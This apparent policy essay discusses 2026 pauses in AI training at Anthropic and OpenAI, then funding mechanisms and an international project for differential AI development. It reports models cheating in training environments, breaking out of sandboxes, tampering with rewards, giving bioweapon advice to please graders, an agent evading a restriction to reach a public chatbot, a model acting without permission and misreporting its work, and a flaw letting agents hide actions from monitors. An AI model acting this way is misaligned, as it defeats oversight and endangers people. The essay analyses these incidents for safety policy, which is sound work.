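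By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. It also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide its thinking. During the freeze, it found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using, including broken tasks and tasks that rewarded cheating. Human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings from the automatic monitors as false alarms.

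Anthropic then tested how much such flaws matter by training a model on 80 real environments that models had cheated in or could have. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model didn't behave nearly as badly, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. This is good evidence that bad environments can damage a model's character as well as waste computing power. It doesn't show how much harm a few flawed environments do among many sound ones, and Anthropic thinks misalignment has other causes too.

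Anthropic later paused higher-risk environments after incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. It built a monitor to catch escape attempts and modified the monitor so that training wouldn't reward the model for evading it. On 31 August, Anthropic reported that most reinforcement learning had resumed. Some environments remained paused until they had a manual review, and others until a better version of the monitor was ready.

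Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, following the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research systems and on 20 July shut down the service that ran its training workspaces. Staff then reviewed the paused work case by case to decide what could restart. In August, OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment work to new, more secure systems first.

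That order of priority is the clearest case among these pauses of favouring safety research over capability research. For example, if capability work stops for 14 days and safety work for 4, safety research gains 10 days on capability research. OpenAI hasn't published how much sooner its safety researchers got back to work, so the actual gain is unknown.

The new monitoring may slow OpenAI more than the two-week pause did. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it covers. If computing power were the only limit and OpenAI monitored everything, a fixed budget would pay for a sixth less work, equivalent to losing two months every year. The real loss is smaller, because training also involves computation that doesn't need this monitoring.

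In the spring, Anthropic also temporarily reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work. These moves probably changed the balance between safety and capability more directly than most training environments could.

### The restart in October

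OpenAI's September pause came after an agent that was supposed to be working offline got around a restriction and reached a public chatbot on 20 September, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI's August rules required staff to pause a run if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, at least for the highest-priority alerts. Fortune had described pauses under these rules as automatic, while OpenAI's own description left them to staff.

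Before resuming training on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of the new system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before the restart. In a trial review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had found other weaknesses, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this by late October. The public evidence that the restart was safe therefore comes mainly from OpenAI itself.

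OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) makes some of the changes standing policy. The company considers training frontier models responsible only if the models have no live internet access during training. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee these decisions.

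OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which sometimes went ahead without permission and misreported what it had done. Mint's account suggests that OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence on difficult tasks against the risk of unauthorised actions. Much of what Kimi K2.7 Code gained from its programming tasks also seems to have been persistence. An environment that rewards finishing the job can therefore affect a model's behaviour as well as its general capability, but a benchmark that counts completed tasks will record only an improvement.

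In each of these cases, the company stopped because something had gone wrong or because a model might have crossed a capability threshold, not because capability research had outpaced safety research. A pause can still help safety research catch up. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, as saying that pacing means laboratories giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not a delay of fixed length. Axios adds that nothing guarantees laboratories will take that time under market pressure.

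### Grants, prizes and purchase commitments

A funder who wants protective AI can pay for the work in advance or for the result. This choice affects which of the four premises the funder has to take on trust.

A grant pays for the work whether or not it succeeds. It suits a small team that can't afford to build a training environment first. The funder can also attach conditions, such as tests of general capability and free access for university researchers, while there is still time to influence the design. But the funder has to judge the claim before seeing any evidence.

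A funder can offer a prize to whoever first reaches a stated standard. It doesn't have to guess who will succeed, but it has less control over the spillover into general capability. If ten teams train models to win, all ten add to general capability, though only one is paid. Every developer also learns from the rules exactly what to train for, so a mistake in the grader can misdirect the whole field. The funder could limit both problems by keeping the final test secret and refusing to pay for a model that gains more than a set amount of general capability.

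An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, on terms set beforehand. Suppose a funder offers $50 for each of the first 40,000 hours that university groups spend using a tool that finds 70% of hidden behaviours with few false alarms. The funder would pay at most $2 million, and nothing if nobody builds the tool. Because payment depends on use, the developer has a reason to get the tool to the people who need it.

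Developers have to pay their own costs before they earn anything from the commitment. If a team thinks it has a one-in-four chance of earning the full $2 million, the commitment is worth $500,000 to it on average. A team that would have to spend $600,000 will probably decline, but it may accept if it also receives a $150,000 grant. Large laboratories can take such risks without a grant, so a commitment on its own tends to attract the companies with the most capable models, which may be fine for distribution but bad for spillover.

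Whatever the form of payment, a laboratory that already planned to build the tool mostly gains more money for everything else.

### A proposal for an international project

Governments could combine such incentives with restrictions. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* objects to plans that would put all frontier AI development under one international body, because such a body would hold back the most useful capabilities along with the most dangerous ones. Forethought would restrict only the dangerous ones, permit the rest and encourage those that help people handle the risks.

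It treats skill at AI research as the most worrying capability, because fully automating that research could make progress extremely fast. The international project would therefore have a monopoly on training runs that use more than a certain amount of computing power and aim to automate machine-learning research or chip design. The monopoly would also cover work towards other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens.

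Governments could enforce this by requiring a permit for every run above the limit and granting permits to trusted companies that accept oversight and agree not to improve research automation meaningfully. Or they could let companies train without permits but ban large models that meaningfully improve research automation. Forethought considers permits more restrictive but less risky than a ban alone. Only a handful of companies can afford such runs, so under either approach inspectors could test models at regular intervals or work inside the companies.

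The capabilities to encourage include forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, rapid education and help with finding agreements that benefit all sides. Governments could support tools for these purposes with grants, prizes and advance purchases, or the project could build the tools itself. Forethought expects industry to prefer this to a general ban, since companies could still sell advanced AI. Countries outside the project would have less reason to race if they shared the benefits. Some tools would be worth giving even to a rival, because a treaty that helps both sides is easier to reach when both can see that it helps them.

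The author calls the proposal a work in progress and doesn't plan to develop it further. It leaves two serious problems unsolved: covering every dangerous capability and stopping people from adding forbidden skills to permitted models.

A reader objected that it would be hard to define clearly what counts as AI that can meaningfully do AI research by itself. The proposal compares the rule to laws against financial fraud, which work although nobody can list every kind of fraud in advance. The comparison is only partly convincing, because fraud normally involves intent, while a model can become good at something its developer never aimed for, as Anthropic says happened with Mythos Preview's hacking. A rule based on what companies aim for would miss such cases, and a rule based on results would apply only once the model could already do the research.

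Even a single company can find the line hard to draw. In February 2026, Anthropic said that ruling out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached its research threshold, as then worded, required more subjective judgements than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It revised the wording in April and again in July, when it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Inspectors could make the line somewhat clearer by examining training environments as well as finished models. A company that trains models on thousands of graded machine-learning experiments would struggle to deny that it is trying to automate research. But ordinary programming tasks teach many of the same skills, and banning those would remove most of the commercial freedom that makes the proposal attractive.

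The other problem is fine-tuning, a small amount of further training on a finished model. Someone could take a permitted forecasting model and train it to do AI research. Since fine-tuning uses little computing power, it could fall below the limit unless the law also counted the original training. Esvelt's results on pandemic agents suggest that fine-tuning can be cheap when a model's weights are public. Governments could require companies to keep the weights of large permitted models secure, but that would end the release of the most capable open models and make the proposal much less acceptable to industry.

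Forethought accepts that these difficulties may prove too great, but thinks a large gain in helpful capabilities could still justify a small increase in danger. The size of that increase depends on how much training in forecasting or negotiation also improves research skill. Somebody would have to measure this effect before governments relied on this argument.

### A record of the decision

A laboratory, funder or government agency can make its reasoning easier to check by writing it down before proceeding. The example below uses the invented interpretability start-up from earlier, with six runs of each kind of training. A funder is deciding whether to pay for a larger version of the environment.

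| Entry | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Who will use the model for what, by when, and what they could do otherwise | Five university groups will find 70% of hidden behaviours by June 2027, which they couldn't otherwise do before 2028 |
| Measured spillover | Changes in general capability and in safety properties, with margins of error | General capability is 3 points above no extra training and 1 below ordinary training (95% interval for the second: −2.3 to +0.3); honest reporting is 6 points worse than with no extra training |
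| Counterfactual | Who else would do the work, and what the money or computing power would otherwise buy | No similar environment is known; the laboratory would otherwise buy programming tasks |
| Recipients | Who gets the tasks and who gets the trained model | One laboratory gets the tasks; the five groups get the model by March 2027 |
| Stopping condition | The result, date or incident that ends the project, and who acts on it | The funder stops paying if honest reporting isn't back to its original level in the next version, or if the groups have no access by March |
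| Outside reviewer | Who checks the evidence, and what they may see and publish | A team with no stake in the start-up sees all the results and publishes its opinion |

On these figures, the funder shouldn't yet pay for a larger version. The model reached 70% only on the start-up's own tests. It also reported its work less honestly, which could make its findings harder to trust. A small grant to repair the environment and repeat the tests would be easier to justify.

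The funder should fill in the stopping condition before it sees the next results, when neither side knows which answer it will want. The condition also has to work in practice. OpenAI's monitor detected the September escape within minutes, but the run went on for hours, so the record for a training run should name the person who can stop it and how long they have to do so. Anthropic's reviewers had wrongly dismissed warnings, so anyone who overrides one should have to record a reason. Because a funder can't take an environment back from the laboratory that bought it, the strictest check should come before the first delivery.

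Anthropic's policy offers a useful standard for reviewers' independence. Outside reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff, and their income shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. But the policy requires outside review only when the trust requests it, or when a report covers a model past the research threshold and the public version omits important information. A funder could require review from the start. It should also give the reviewer the right to retest after a fix, since METR and Redwood Research could report the flaws they found at OpenAI but hadn't confirmed that the fixes worked.
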